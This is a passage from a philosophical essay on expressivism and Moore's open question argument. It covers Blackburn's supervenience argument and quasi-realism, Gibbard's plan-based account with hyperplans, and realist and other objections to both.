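Blackburn replies that Parfit has only added another cognition, which leaves open how any cognition is connected with motivation. He asks us to imagine a society whose members have perfect beliefs about which facts are reasons, and are aware that they are reasons, but whose beliefs engage no desires, concerns or feelings. Parfit's view seems to allow such a society, but Blackburn thinks it is impossible because we could not interpret these beliefs as its morality.

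Blackburn's example is about a whole society because he accepts that an individual, or even a society in some part of its life, can recognise that something is wrong and not be moved. He compares morality with money. One shopkeeper may not care whether she gets paid, but if people in general didn't care about money, it wouldn't be money. This is a better answer to the villain than putting all his moral words in inverted commas, as Hare might have done, but it weakens the link between judgment and attitude. If the fact that other people care about wrongness allows an indifferent person to sincerely judge that an act is wrong, her judgment doesn't include the attitude. We then can't explain why the question seems open *to her* simply by saying that she has yet to decide what to favour. Parfit could also say that the people in Blackburn's story have true moral beliefs and a terrible defect of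 will. Blackburn finds that description unintelligible, but a reader who doesn't will find his argument less convincing.

### The ban on mixed worlds

Blackburn has another argument, which he first gave in 1971 and restated in *Spreading the Word* (1984). It concerns supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. Nearly everyone accepts this. If someone says that two acts are exactly alike in their motives, circumstances, effects and everything else, but that only one was wrong, we can't make sense of her claim. Blackburn thinks that moral realists, who hold that moral judgments describe moral states of affairs, can't explain why.

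For a small example, suppose that Ana borrows money from a friend, promises to return it by Friday, spends it on a concert and lies about it. Let N be a full description of what she did, including her motives, the history of the friendship and all the consequences, but with no moral words in it. Ben, in another town, does something that also fits N exactly. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and there are four ways for wrongness to be distributed over these two acts in a world that contains both:

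| | Ana's act | Ben's act | Do moral concepts allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | wrong | wrong | yes |
| World 2 | not wrong | not wrong | yes |
| World 3 | wrong | not wrong | no |
| World 4 | not wrong | wrong | no |

The open question allows both World 1 and World 2. N means neither "wrong" nor "not wrong", so someone can take either view of N acts without misunderstanding a word. Supervenience rules out Worlds 3 and 4, which are mixed. With ten N acts there would be 1,024 possible distributions, and supervenience would exclude all but two.

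For a realist like Moore, the wrongness of Ana's act is a state of affairs in addition to its being N. If being N leaves it undecided whether an act is also wrong, we would expect that Ana's act could be wrong while Ben's, which is also N, was not, but this is impossible. Blackburn compares this to a world in which some people of a certain kind do the right thing and others of that kind do the wrong thing, but there is "a ban on them travelling to the same place". The realist can say that the ban is necessary, but this only repeats what he was supposed to explain.

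An expressivist can appeal to the input and output picture, on which we moralize to guide choices by the features of our options. If someone condemned Ana and excused Ben while admitting no difference between their acts, nobody could learn from her what to avoid. So anyone who guides choice has to respond to all N acts in the same way, but guiding choice doesn't require any particular response. (Gibbard reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of planning.) Worlds 1 and 2 then correspond to two attitudes that a competent speaker could take to N acts, and there is no property that has to be prevented from belonging to one act and not the other.

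This explanation has a weak point. People often laugh at a joke the first time and not the second, and we don't accuse them of misunderstanding "funny". Comedians can still plan their acts, because they only need audiences to be fairly predictable. If amusement can vary like this, Blackburn has to explain why moral attitudes can't. He can't just say that we only call an attitude moral if it is consistent, since we could then ask why people bother to have such attitudes.

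Blackburn's best answer is probably one he gives to Parfit for a different purpose. People voice moral attitudes for others to accept or reject, so that they can coordinate. He prefers sailing and his wife prefers hill-walking, but they disagree only when they have to take a holiday together. People rarely need to coordinate what amuses them. If Ana asks why she gets the blame and Ben doesn't, "the two acts were exactly alike, but only yours was wrong" gives her nothing to accept or dispute. The need to coordinate makes a strict demand for consistency understandable, but it doesn't prove that people who coordinated by slightly looser rules wouldn't be moralizing.

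### Realist replies

The most popular realist reply is that Blackburn is wrong about which worlds are possible. Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, describes two versions. Sydney Shoemaker argued that we compare actual situations with merely possible ones all the time, and that it would be absurd to call an actual N act wrong and a merely possible one fine. James Dreier borrowed Hare's example of St Francis. If Francis was a good man, then any possible person exactly like him in every natural respect would have been good too. On this view, if one N act is wrong in any world, all N acts are wrong in every world. Either World 1 or World 2 is therefore impossible, but we can't learn which from the meanings of the words, just as we can't learn from the meaning of "water" that water is H2O. There are then no longer two possible worlds for the ban to keep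 apart, and Shoemaker concluded that Blackburn was trying to explain "a non-fact".

Noonan, a realist on this question himself, thinks that the reply works only against the 1984 version. The 1971 version didn't mention worlds, and one can state it using only the idea of what we can know a priori, which here means by reflecting on what words mean, without investigating anything:

1. We can know a priori that things alike in every natural respect are alike morally.
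2. For any natural description, however long, we can't know a priori that whatever fits it is good, or that whatever fits it is wrong.

Blackburn can still ask a realist to explain how both claims can be true. This version also makes the argument's connection to openness clearer, because the second claim is that the question stays open for every description. The argument therefore can't persuade a naturalist who denies that claim. But it gives everyone else a further reason to prefer the expressivist explanation, because that explanation also accounts for the first claim.

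Noonan then tries to explain both claims on the realist's behalf. He uses an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but nobody can work this out from the name. Suppose that Tom and Dick have the same acquaintances. We know a priori that if Tom is acquainted with Julius, so is Dick. But given a list of Tom's acquaintances that includes Judson, we can't tell a priori whether Tom is acquainted with Julius. This has the same form as the two claims about morals, and nobody finds it mysterious.

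Moral words might work like "Julius". Following Hume, Noonan suggests that "virtue" names whichever natural property of character gives us a pleasing feeling of approval when we contemplate it. According to Hume, this turns out to be being useful or agreeable to oneself or to others. Two characters alike in every natural respect must then both have the property or both lack it. But we have to investigate to find out which property it is, so the question "This trait is useful, but is it a virtue?" is open. Similarly, if "wrong" names the natural feature of acts that makes us disapprove of them, Ana's and Ben's acts both have the feature or both lack it, which explains the ban on mixed worlds.

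Noonan has shown that Blackburn was too quick to say that realists can have no explanation. But Noonan's own explanation is available only to realists who think goodness is a natural property, which Moore denied. *Anti reductionism and supervenience* criticises an attempt at an explanation by Russ Shafer-Landau, a more recent realist, and warns that explanations that work for the mind's dependence on the body may not work for morals. *Dreier on the supervenience argument against robust realism* (2017) argues that even naturalists can explain supervenience only by assuming that any combination of natural properties, perhaps an infinite one, is itself a natural property. If the acts we disapprove of have nothing in common except a place on an endless list, it isn't obvious that "wrong" names a single natural property.

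Noonan's account also makes openness harder to explain. On his view, someone who asserts that eating fish is wrong makes the same claim as someone who asserts that it has a natural characteristic that causes disapproval in us. So a person who grants that an act has that characteristic should have no further question about whether it is wrong. But someone in a slave-owning society can grant that helping a runaway has whatever feature makes him and everyone around him disapprove, and still wonder whether it is wrong. Ayer had applied this test to subjectivism. Noonan could restrict "us" to impartial and well-informed people, but he would then have to answer Stevenson's example of an aristocrat who doesn't care what the well-informed majority approves of.

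This is awkward for him because he counts psychological features as natural. By his own standards, there seems to be one natural description from which we can infer wrongness a priori, contrary to the second claim. He might reply that N can't contain words like "us". On this account, moral doubt would remain after a full description of the world for much the same reason that a traveller with a perfect map may still wonder where she is. But someone can know who "we" are and still have the doubt.

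Disagreement is also a problem for Noonan. He imagines talking to a reincarnated medieval samurai who denies that honour killing is wrong. Noonan allows that the two of them may not really disagree, because they may mean different people by "us". However, most readers suppose that Hare's missionary and cannibals did disagree. As things stand, supervenience counts strongly against Moore's kind of realism. Against naturalists it is only part of a comparison, in which Noonan can match Blackburn on consistency but does worse on the open question itself.

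### "Is it really good?"

Blackburn's account seems to have its own difficulty. If moral judgments express attitudes, it isn't clear what people mean when they say that moral claims are true, that they know some of them, or that they used to be wrong about others. Geach, who had criticised Hare on "good", raised the best-known objection in 1965. Someone who says "If it's good to be kind to your mother, it's good to be kind to your father" hasn't praised kindness to anyone, and "If hurray for being kind to your mother" isn't grammatical. John Mackie, an Oxford philosopher, thought that ordinary moral talk was in error because it assumes moral facts and there aren't any. Blackburn thought that nothing was wrong with the talk and that philosophers had misunderstood it. He tries to justify it starting from attitudes alone, a project he calls quasi-realism.

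The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* distinguishes a slow track from a fast track. On the slow track, Blackburn takes one construction at a time and looks for the attitude it could express. Geach's sentence, for example, might express disapproval of anyone who approves of kindness to mothers but not to fathers. On the fast track, he begins with the word "true". Many philosophers think that "It's true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "Stealing is wrong". If so, anyone entitled to say that stealing is wrong is also entitled to say that it's true, and to use much other realist-sounding talk.

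If quasi-realists end up saying everything that realists say, people will ask how the two differ. Hossein Khani, in *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, quotes Blackburn's answer that the contrast lies in "the theory which gives you the right to say them". Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that the theory needs a serious notion of representation. Saying that there is a table in the room answers to what is in the room, whereas greeting someone or making a promise doesn't, and moral speech is basically practical, as greetings and promises are. He admitted that if expressivists gave up this contrast, they would have no position left to defend. They would also lose the explanation of openness, because it depends on moral judgments being outputs. Quasi-realists therefore have to stop short of complete agreement with realists.

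Blackburn's favourite model comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher of the 1920s. Ramsey held that someone who gives a horse a good chance of winning is expressing her confidence, which shows in the bets she would make. In *All Souls Night* Blackburn imagines Bill, a shrewd bookmaker who can offer 100 to 1 against horses like Eclipse and still make a profit, while his rival Kevin dares offer only 10 to 1. Bill sometimes regrets trusting a stable boy's gossip and says that he was wrong about Eclipse's chances. He is then revising his confidence by standards he already uses, such as attention to the horse's fitness and record, rather than confessing something about his psychology. None of these standards is what "likely to win" means, so someone can grant that Eclipse has a champion jockey and still sensibly ask whether he is likely to win.

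Similarly, quasi-realists hear "Is it really good?" as a question that people ask within ethics. To answer it we look again at the thing and at how we are responding to it, and we consider whether we have been ignorant, unsympathetic or unimaginative. Parfit objected that expressivists can't say what would make a new attitude an improvement, as opposed to merely different, without already assuming that it is less likely to be mistaken. Blackburn answers that we judge improvements by our own standards, as Bill does, and that these can include a suspicion that our standards need improving. A person lying awake may worry that she is falling short. That is a different worry from whether she is falling short *in her own opinion*, since she may be afraid that her opinion of herself is too high. (Andy Egan has argued that Blackburn still can't make sense of someone's suspecting that her own most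 stable moral convictions are wrong.)

This is also why Blackburn isn't a subjectivist. Suppose someone asks whether kicking dogs for fun would be all right if everybody approved of it. A subjectivist who thinks moral truth depends on what people approve of has to say that it would. Blackburn treats the question as a request for a verdict on an imagined place where people happily kick dogs. He judges that place by what happens to the dogs, which the approval does nothing to improve, so he says that kicking dogs for fun is wrong whatever anyone thinks. He uses his own sensibility to reach this verdict because he has nothing else to reach it with, but the verdict isn't about his sensibility.

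A question can therefore stay open in Moore's sense after someone has made up her mind. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that he believes there ought to be a minimum wage but doesn't claim to know it, because he isn't an economist and an economist might have a good argument that it does harm. Although no description of unkindness means "wrong", he does claim to know that we shouldn't be unkind to children, because he can't imagine an improvement in his outlook that would change his answer.

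## Gibbard: moral questions as questions of what to do

Blackburn explains openness by attitudes such as approval, and people often have mixed attitudes. In *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2005) see nothing wrong with a man having mixed feelings about courting a woman. It is much harder to imagine him planning both to court her and not to court her. Plans have to be consistent, much as beliefs do, which is why Allan Gibbard thinks plans can give moral judgments a logic.

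### What is at issue

Gibbard's favourite of Moore's arguments is the one he calls "What's at issue?" In his lectures *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2006), he describes two people who agree on all the facts of empirical science but disagree about the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong may know every natural fact, understand every word and reason faultlessly, so Gibbard asks what they are disagreeing about.

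Suppose Sidgwick holds that only pleasure is worth wanting, and someone else thinks achievement is too, even when it gives no pleasure. If "worth wanting" meant "pleasant", Sidgwick's opponent would be saying that some things that give no pleasure are pleasant, and we could refute him with a dictionary. Moore concluded that such people disagree about a non-natural property. Gibbard holds that they disagree about what to do. Sidgwick is for choosing a pleasant afternoon over a productive one every time, and his opponent is not.

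The argument assumes that both people understand their words, and a hedonist like Frankena's would deny that they do. Gibbard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that it is a complex question whether Moore's arguments can be made to work, and that his own book on meaning begins by supposing they do. He asks what two such people could be disagreeing about if Moore has described them correctly.

Gibbard also thinks biology explains why we ask questions of this kind. Knowing where a lion is does not help an animal that tries to pet it, so animals need suitable aims as well as accurate information. Humans can put the question of what to aim for into words. Suppose Gibbard decides to help a man in need because he thinks he ought to. A complete scientific account of Gibbard would include this thought and its causes, but not a fact that he was right. Science could therefore explain why we ask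 what to do without answering the question.

### "The thing to do" and "okay to do"

Gibbard begins by stipulating the meaning of the phrase "the thing to do", so that nobody can accuse him of misdescribing English. To conclude that fleeing the building is the thing to do is just to decide to flee. He then hypothesizes that "ought" works in a similar way. In an example he gave Marshall, someone who knows exactly what will happen can want to touch a hot stove tomorrow without contradiction. When Gibbard says that touching it is clearly not the thing to do, he is expressing a plan not to touch it.

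The phrase doesn't fit cases where options tie. Someone who finds two trains equally convenient will pick one without thinking she ought to take it rather than the other. She rules out the slower trains and then picks from the rest, because otherwise she would be stuck like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equal bales of hay. Gibbard counts only the ruling out as normative judgment. To believe that an act is okay to do is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to.

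In *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022), Seth Yalcin argues that judging an act permissible is a different state from deciding to do it. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard agrees and admits that his word "plan" was misleading. He now prefers to talk of what people permit, require or forbid themselves to do. "Plan" is still a convenient word for this, as long as it doesn't include picking between tied options.

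It may seem circular to explain believing that an act is permissible as permitting it to oneself. Ayer faced the same complaint about approval, since approving of a thing might just be believing that it is good. Gibbard answers that we can identify both states by how they lead to action, without using the word "permissible". People tend to promote what they approve of, and someone who has finished deliberating does one of the things she permits herself.

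Most people have far more opinions about what others should do than they have plans. On Gibbard's account, if Holmes thinks that Watson ought to pack, he requires himself to pack in the hypothetical case where he is in Watson's exact situation. Holmes will never be in that situation, but he can have a view about what to do in it.

In everyday English, "ought" doesn't always settle what to do. Silk (2022), in *Weak and strong necessity modals*, argues that "ought" is weaker than "must" because it lets a speaker leave open whether the requirement actually holds. Gibbard accepts that people sometimes use "ought" for a consideration that others could outweigh, but he wants to explain the "ought" that answers the question of what to do. He uses Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who has to choose between caring for his mother and joining the resistance. If the young man asks a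 friend what he ought to do, and the friend says firmly "You ought to join up!", the friend has answered that question.

Gibbard's account ties this "ought" closely to action. If someone stays in bed while insisting that she must get up right now, he has sometimes held that she doesn't really believe it at that moment. Perhaps she keeps thinking "I must get up, but not quite yet". Many philosophers think she can be fully convinced and still stay in bed.

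### Wrongness and what to feel

An act can be silly or imprudent without being morally wrong, so a judgment of wrongness has to involve more than a plan not to do the act. In Gibbard's lectures, to think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. He treats these judgments as plans too, though they are plans for what to feel. (He also extends the account to what to believe.)

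If you take the last piece of cake that I was hoping to have, for example, I may briefly resent you. The resentment may fade when I reflect that you had as much right to the cake as I did. I can't choose to stop resenting you the way I can choose to put down a fork. But feelings respond to some extent to judgments about whether they are warranted, so my judgment that resentment is unwarranted works rather like a plan not to resent people in cases like this one.

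Gibbard later changed which feelings this account relies on because of an objection from the philosopher Howard Nye. Guilt and resentment are responses to an act already done, but we also need the idea of wrongness while we are deciding what to do. In his *Reply*, Gibbard accepts Nye's proposal that an act is wrong if one must feel obligated not to do it, where "must" means it would be unfitting not to feel this way. Thus to say that it is wrong to cut an article out of a library journal is to say that anyone tempted to do it must feel obligated not to.

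On either version, someone can know exactly how many readers will miss the article and how annoyed they will be, and still ask whether cutting it out is wrong, because she is asking how to feel about doing it. People sometimes agree that an act is foolish but disagree about whether it is wrong, as Gibbard's account predicts they could.

### Pairing worlds with plans

Gibbard turns this into a formal model by adding plans to a standard model of belief. There, a belief rules out some possible worlds. For example, believing that the train leaves at noon rules out every world in which it leaves at another time. Gibbard pairs each world with a hyperplan, an idealised complete plan that permits at least one available option and forbids the rest in every situation any person could be in. The content of a judgment is the set of world–hyperplan pairs at which the judgment holds.

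Take Mira, who has a free afternoon and two options. Option A is to swim in the lake, and option B is to finish a table that she is building. In world *w*, A would give her the most pleasure and B would be the greater achievement. Hyperplan *h1* always picks the most pleasant option, while *h2* always picks the one with the most achievement. If *w* is the actual world, two pairs matter:

| Judgment | At (*w*, *h1*) | At (*w*, *h2*) |
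|---|---|---|
| A gives the most pleasure | holds | holds |
| B is the greater achievement | holds | holds |
| Mira wants to swim more than she wants to finish the table | same answer as at (*w*, *h2*) | same answer as at (*w*, *h1*) |
| A is the thing to do | holds | fails |
| B is the thing to do | fails | holds |

Whether a descriptive sentence holds at a pair depends only on the pair's world. If we keep *w* and replace *h1* with *h2*, nothing changes about the lake, the table or Mira's desires. So any descriptive sentence, however long, holds at both pairs or at neither. "A is the thing to do" holds at only one, so no descriptive sentence has the same content. This argument covers all descriptive definitions at once, whereas Moore had to test them one at a time.

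It also covers descriptions of people's plans. "Mira plans to do whatever is most pleasant" is a claim about Mira's mind, and if it is true in *w*, it holds at both pairs. Someone can accept it and still ask whether A is the thing to do. The model thus separates Gibbard's view from subjectivism, on which a report of Mira's plan would settle the matter, at least for Mira.

Facts still affect what Mira should do. Suppose that in another world, *v*, the lake is freezing and finishing the table would be more pleasant. Then *h1* picks B in *v*. If Mira plans by *h1* and learns that she is in *v* rather than *w*, she will change her mind about what to do without changing her plan. Yalcin makes the same point with Holmes, who thinks he ought to pack, learns he has missed the train, then thinks he needn't.

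Gibbard gave Marshall an example of the same pattern in moral talk. "Slavery was bad" is consistent with opposing suffering and believing that slavery caused it, and also with opposing unprofitable institutions and believing that slavery was unprofitable. Two people could therefore both say that slavery was bad while having quite different plans and beliefs about slavery.

The model assumes rather than proves that there is a gap between describing and planning. It lets worlds and hyperplans vary independently, which is why the sentences in the table can hold at different pairs. A hedonist who thinks that "the thing to do" means "the most pleasant thing" would delete (*w*, *h2*) as impossible. A realist such as Moore could include facts about what people ought to do in the worlds themselves and dispense with hyperplans. The mathematics can't prove either of them wrong. The reason for keeping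 both pairs is still that someone can plan by *h2* in *w* without being confused about the facts or the words, which is the possibility Moore's argument relies on.

The model does help to show what kind of question remains open. One of the worlds is actual, so there is a fact about which one we are in, but as Yalcin points out, there is no "actual hyperplan". If Mira has worked out that she is in *w* and still hasn't decided between *h1* and *h2*, there isn't another fact for her to find.

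Gibbard told Marshall that "Torture for fun is wrong" is as true as anything could be. Like Blackburn, he thinks that calling the claim true more or less amounts to agreeing with it. Philip Pettit has objected that the judgments Gibbard describes are really beliefs, which would make the account cognitivist.

### Asking without approving

Geach's objection about "If it's good to be kind to your mother" is one form of the Frege–Geach problem, which is especially awkward for expressivist explanations of the open question. Someone who asks whether pleasure is good does not express approval of pleasure, and may not approve of it. If "good" gets its meaning from the approval it expresses, it seems to have no meaning in the question that expressivists want to explain. And if it has some other meaning there, "Yes, pleasure is good" doesn't answer the question.

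Gibbard can give the sentence the same content, a set of pairs, whether a person asserts it, denies it or wonders about it. Someone who accepts that A is the thing to do rules out every pair outside this set, and someone who rejects it rules out every pair inside. Someone who wonders whether A is the thing to do leaves open some pairs of each kind. So when Mira knows that she is in *w* and asks what to do, (*w*, *h1*) and (*w*, *h2*) are both possibilities for her. She has to understand what it would be to settle on A, but she need not have settled on it.

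This also separates being undecided from being indifferent. Let *h3* be a hyperplan that permits both A and B in Mira's situation. If she has ruled out every hyperplan except *h3*, she has decided that either option is okay, and she can toss a coin. If she hasn't ruled out *h1* or *h2*, she is still undecided, and tossing a coin would end her deliberation without answering the question. She doesn't favour A over B in either case, so an account based only on what she favours would miss the difference.

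Reasoning works by ruling out hyperplans. Suppose someone accepts that if swimming is the thing for Mira to do, it is also the thing for her brother to do. He has ruled out every hyperplan that requires Mira to swim but doesn't require it of her brother. He may still think that neither of them should swim. If he later concludes that Mira should swim, he also rules out every hyperplan that doesn't require it of her. All the remaining hyperplans require her brother to swim, so he can't consistently deny that her brother should swim.

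All this relies on the idea that someone who rules out a plan disagrees with someone who adopts it. Philosophers usually explain disagreement by saying that two people's claims can't both be true. Gibbard takes disagreement as basic and uses it to explain negation, so accepting "A is not the thing to do" means disagreeing with "A is the thing to do". The philosopher Mark Schroeder complained in 2008 that this leaves the important part unexplained. Gibbard had anticipated such a complaint in a 2003 passage that Yalcin quotes. "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others," he wrote, arguing that other philosophers help themselves to an unexplained notion of truth.

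Yalcin thinks this is a little glib, because philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker have worked hard to explain what gives beliefs their content. But he also argues that anyone can use pairs of worlds and hyperplans without adopting Gibbard's view of disagreement. Explaining what Mira is asking requires only the pairs. If Gibbard's account of negation fails, Gibbard won't be able to explain why plans have the logic they do, but we will still be able to say what it is to be undecided between them.

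### An identity that is true and still open

Moore inferred that goodness and pleasantness are different properties because "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Gibbard accepts the claim about meaning but rejects the inference. He told Marshall that we must distinguish what it means to say that I ought to do something from what being the thing I ought to do consists in. It may consist in being what will make me happiest, but "ought" doesn't *mean* this. If it did, "You ought to maximise your happiness" would be a tautology.

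Gibbard thinks that the *concept* of being okay to do isn't descriptive, but that the *property* it picks out may be a natural one. He compares this with the concept of water, which picks out H2O.

The comparison is misleading in one respect. Someone who knows all the chemistry has no reason left to wonder whether water is H2O. But the claim that being the thing to do is the same as being the most pleasant option holds at every pair containing *h1* and fails at every pair containing *h2*. Accepting that claim means adopting a plan, and learning which world is actual will not make anyone adopt one. A hedonist can therefore say that her identity claim is true, and Gibbard can explain why someone who knows all the facts might still doubt it.

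Gibbard also has an argument that there must be some natural property of this kind, whichever one it is. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A plan has to be one that a planner can follow, so it must pick out situations and acts by their descriptive features. If two situations are alike in all these features, nobody can plan to treat them differently.
2. Imagine the goddess Hera, who has decided what is okay to do in every possible situation. List the descriptions of all the acts that she permits. An act is okay by her plan exactly when it fits a description on the list, and fitting one of them is a natural property, though perhaps an infinitely complicated one.
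3. Joe has made few decisions. But however he completed his plans without changing his mind, he would end up accepting that some natural property belongs to all the okay acts and no others.
4. A person is committed to any claim that he would accept in every complete state he could reach without changing his mind. Gibbard calls this the principle of commitment.
5. So Joe is already committed to there being a natural property that constitutes being okay to do, and so is every other consistent planner.

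Each way of completing Joe's plans gives *some* property, but different ways may give different properties, so he can be committed to there being such a property while leaving open which one it is. Gibbard also uses complete plans to explain the ban on mixed worlds. A complete plan can permit or forbid acts exactly like Ana's and Ben's, but it can't permit one and forbid the other. Like the naturalists' explanation of supervenience, the argument needs the assumption that any combination of natural properties, even an infinite one, is itself a natural property.

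Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that the result gives realists what they want. For Gibbard, we have to discover which property "okay" picks out by moral argument, just as we had to discover which property "water" picks out by chemistry. But "water" picks out H2O because of how people use the word and what fills their lakes. The Schroeters imagine Andy, whose only basic aim is to clasp his hands as much as possible, and who uses the word "zing" to express his plans. Gibbard has to say that "zing" means what we mean by "the thing to do". If the thing to do turned out to be whatever promotes human flourishing, then "zing" would pick out promoting human flourishing, even though Andy's use of the word has no connection to flourishing. The Schroeters find it more natural to say that "zing" picks out maximising hand-clasping.

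The drawback of their interpretation is that if Andy is talking only about hand-clasping, he doesn't disagree with someone who recommends flourishing, just as Hare's missionary wouldn't disagree with the cannibals if "good" named a quality. Gibbard can keep the disagreement by accepting the odd result about "zing". But the Schroeters do show that he concedes less to realism than he seems to. We can find out what "water" picks out by investigating lakes and speakers, but on Gibbard's view we can't say what "okay" picks out without endorsing a plan. This weakens his claim to have reconciled expressivism with realism, though it doesn't affect his explanation of why the question is open.

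### Morton's objection

The philosopher Adam Morton objects to step 4 in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*. Morton has no belief about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows he has none. To complete his beliefs without changing his mind, he would have to add a belief on the subject while keeping the belief that he has none, which would then be false.

If Gibbard required completed thinkers to be right about their own minds, every such thinker would believe that her opinions were complete. By the principle of commitment, Morton would be committed *now* to believing that his own opinions are complete, and he knows that they aren't.

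The alternative is to allow any complete and consistent set of beliefs, however odd. Then the principle may be true, but step 3 fails. One such set could include, for each particular okay act, the belief that the act has a certain natural property, along with the belief that there is some unnamed okay act that no suitable property covers. No one could derive a contradiction from this set in a finite number of steps. So one way of completing Joe's beliefs would have him deny that a natural property covers all the okay acts.

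Gibbard's best response is probably to do without imaginary thinkers. On Yalcin's preferred approach, worlds and hyperplans are abstract objects used to model states of mind, and they have no beliefs about themselves. If every hyperplan must treat descriptively identical situations alike, then at every world-hyperplan pair some natural property covers exactly the okay acts, and Joe's commitment follows no matter what he has decided. But the only reason for this requirement is step 1, so the whole conclusion now depends on that step. Gibbard also explains hyperplans as the states of mind of ideal planners, though in his *Reply* he says that he moves freely between talking about ways things may be and beliefs that they are that way.

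Morton has a more general worry that this response does not address. We make many of our plans because we forget things, run out of time and don't know what will happen. A being without these limitations would plan very differently, so what she would accept may be a poor guide to what we should do. This is a good reason to be careful about taking Hera's advice. But Mira's question was open because she was considering two plans, and neither had to be complete.

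### When only one act is possible

The demand for consistency gives plans a logic, but it may be too strict for "should". Margaret Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, describes Ann and Bob, whose lonely great-aunt can have only one visitor this weekend. Bob has promised to visit her, but he is selfish and has booked a luxury holiday. It seems right to say that Bob should visit, but he won't, so Ann should. Ann's going doesn't excuse Bob, so both judgments seem correct even though Ann and Bob can't both visit.

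Shea uses this case against Alisabeth Ayars, another expressivist, who holds that to judge that Bob should visit is to decide that he visit. Nobody can consistently decide that both Ann and Bob visit when only one can. Gibbard avoids the problem because he treats the judgments as plans for two different situations, being in Bob's shoes and being in Ann's, and nobody will ever be in both. But his account then has trouble with judgments that two people should do something *together*, such as that two disgraced officials should both resign. Shea argues that this judgment can mean more than that each of them should resign, because Ann and Bob should each visit but shouldn't visit together. Nobody can be in the shoes of a pair of people, so it isn't clear what situation Gibbard's plan would be for.

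Shea's other case involves only one person. Claire's uncle is in hospital. The best thing she could do is drive there and visit him, and nothing prevents her. But whenever she drives to the hospital, she goes to the spa next door instead. She could stay at home and phone him, but if she drives, she won't be able to call. Actualists think Claire should visit and also that she should stay at home and phone, because phoning is better than what she would do if she drove. Possibilists think she should do only what belongs to the best course of action open to her, so they deny that she should stay at home.

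Both of the actualist's judgments are about Claire's exact situation, so Gibbard can't treat them as plans for different circumstances. No consistent plan requires her both to drive to the hospital and to stay at home, so on his account the actualist contradicts herself. The actualist may well be wrong, but Shea points out that her dispute with possibilists is a substantive one about what people should do, and many philosophers find possibilism implausible. A theory that explains why the meanings of moral words leave moral questions open shouldn't settle this one by its account of what "should" means. The model similarly excludes tragic dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is forbidden, because a hyperplan always permits at least one option. Some philosophers think that people do sometimes face such dilemmas.

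Gibbard could treat plans as relative to sets of options. "Claire should phone" would then express a plan for choosing between phoning and going to the spa, while "Claire should visit" would express a plan for choosing among everything she could do. Shea doesn't say whether expressivists ought to accept this change. Without it, Gibbard has to say that actualists who know all about Claire and understand the word "should" are contradicting themselves.

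## Whether the open question can be turned on expressivism

Shea's complaint about Claire was that Gibbard's account of "should" closes a question that sensible people dispute. Critics make a similar complaint about expressivism as a whole. "I approve of it, but is it good?" seems as sensible as Moore's question about pleasure, and so does "I judge it the thing to do, but shall I do it?" If Moore's question refutes the definition of "good" as "pleasant", these questions may also refute the view that judging a thing good is approving of it or planning for it.

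The usual reply is that Moore's argument applies to proposed synonyms, and expressivists don't offer one for "good". They explain what state of mind a person is in when she judges a thing good, rather than claiming that "good" means "approved of by me". Suppose a psychologist thinks that believing a bridge is safe consists in being disposed to walk across it. Someone can notice that she is disposed to walk across a bridge and still ask whether it is safe. Her question doesn't refute the psychologist, who was explaining what the belief is and not what "safe" means.

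This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't answer every version. Expressivists think the attitude explains the meaning of "good", so people who use the word fluently ought to show some sign of the connection.

### Doubting one's own attitudes

Asking "I approve of it, but is it good?" is much like asking "I believe that grass is green, but is it?" In both cases, the speaker mentions her own state of mind and then asks about something else. Schroeder (2008) argues in *Expression for Expressivists* that expressivists rely on this comparison, which he calls the parity thesis. It holds that "murder is wrong" is related to disapproval of murder exactly as "grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. If so, expressivists should expect the question about approval to be open, since nobody thinks that believing grass is green makes it green.

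Someone unsure about the grass can go and look, but the comparison doesn't tell us what a person who doubts her own approval is unsure about. Blackburn answers that she is wondering whether her approval would survive improvements in her outlook, such as more information or more sympathy. Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many ordinary doubts but argues that it fails for the most fundamental ones.

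Suppose Nora thinks it is fine to eat animals, and nothing she would count as an improvement would change her mind. Her neighbour Paul is just as convinced that it is wrong. Nora can say that Paul is mistaken, however stable his view is by his own standards, because she disagrees with him about animals. But if her own view is mistaken only when improvements would change it, she can't suppose that it is mistaken, because she would be supposing that improvements would change a view that no improvement would change. Egan concludes that a quasi-realist has to think herself immune to a kind of error that she can find in other people.

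An open question argument can also be made against Blackburn's expressivism. The question "I would approve of this after every improvement, but is it good?" seems sensible, yet Blackburn's account appears to close it for the person asking.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, defends the quasi-realist by arguing that Egan conflates "could" with "would". The two do differ. Nobody would ever break a vase that its owner keeps in a locked cabinet, but somebody could. Nora might likewise expect that no improvement would change her mind and still worry that one could. Egan's supporters can reply by describing a conviction that no improvement even could change, and asking whether Nora can suppose that one of her own is like that and also wrong.

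In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), Lenman suggests that the charge of smugness against quasi-realists looks less serious once we consider what sort of vice smugness is. Smug people tend not to listen, and nothing in quasi-realism requires Nora to stop listening to Paul. This is a fair defence of Nora's character, but it doesn't explain what she would be doubting.

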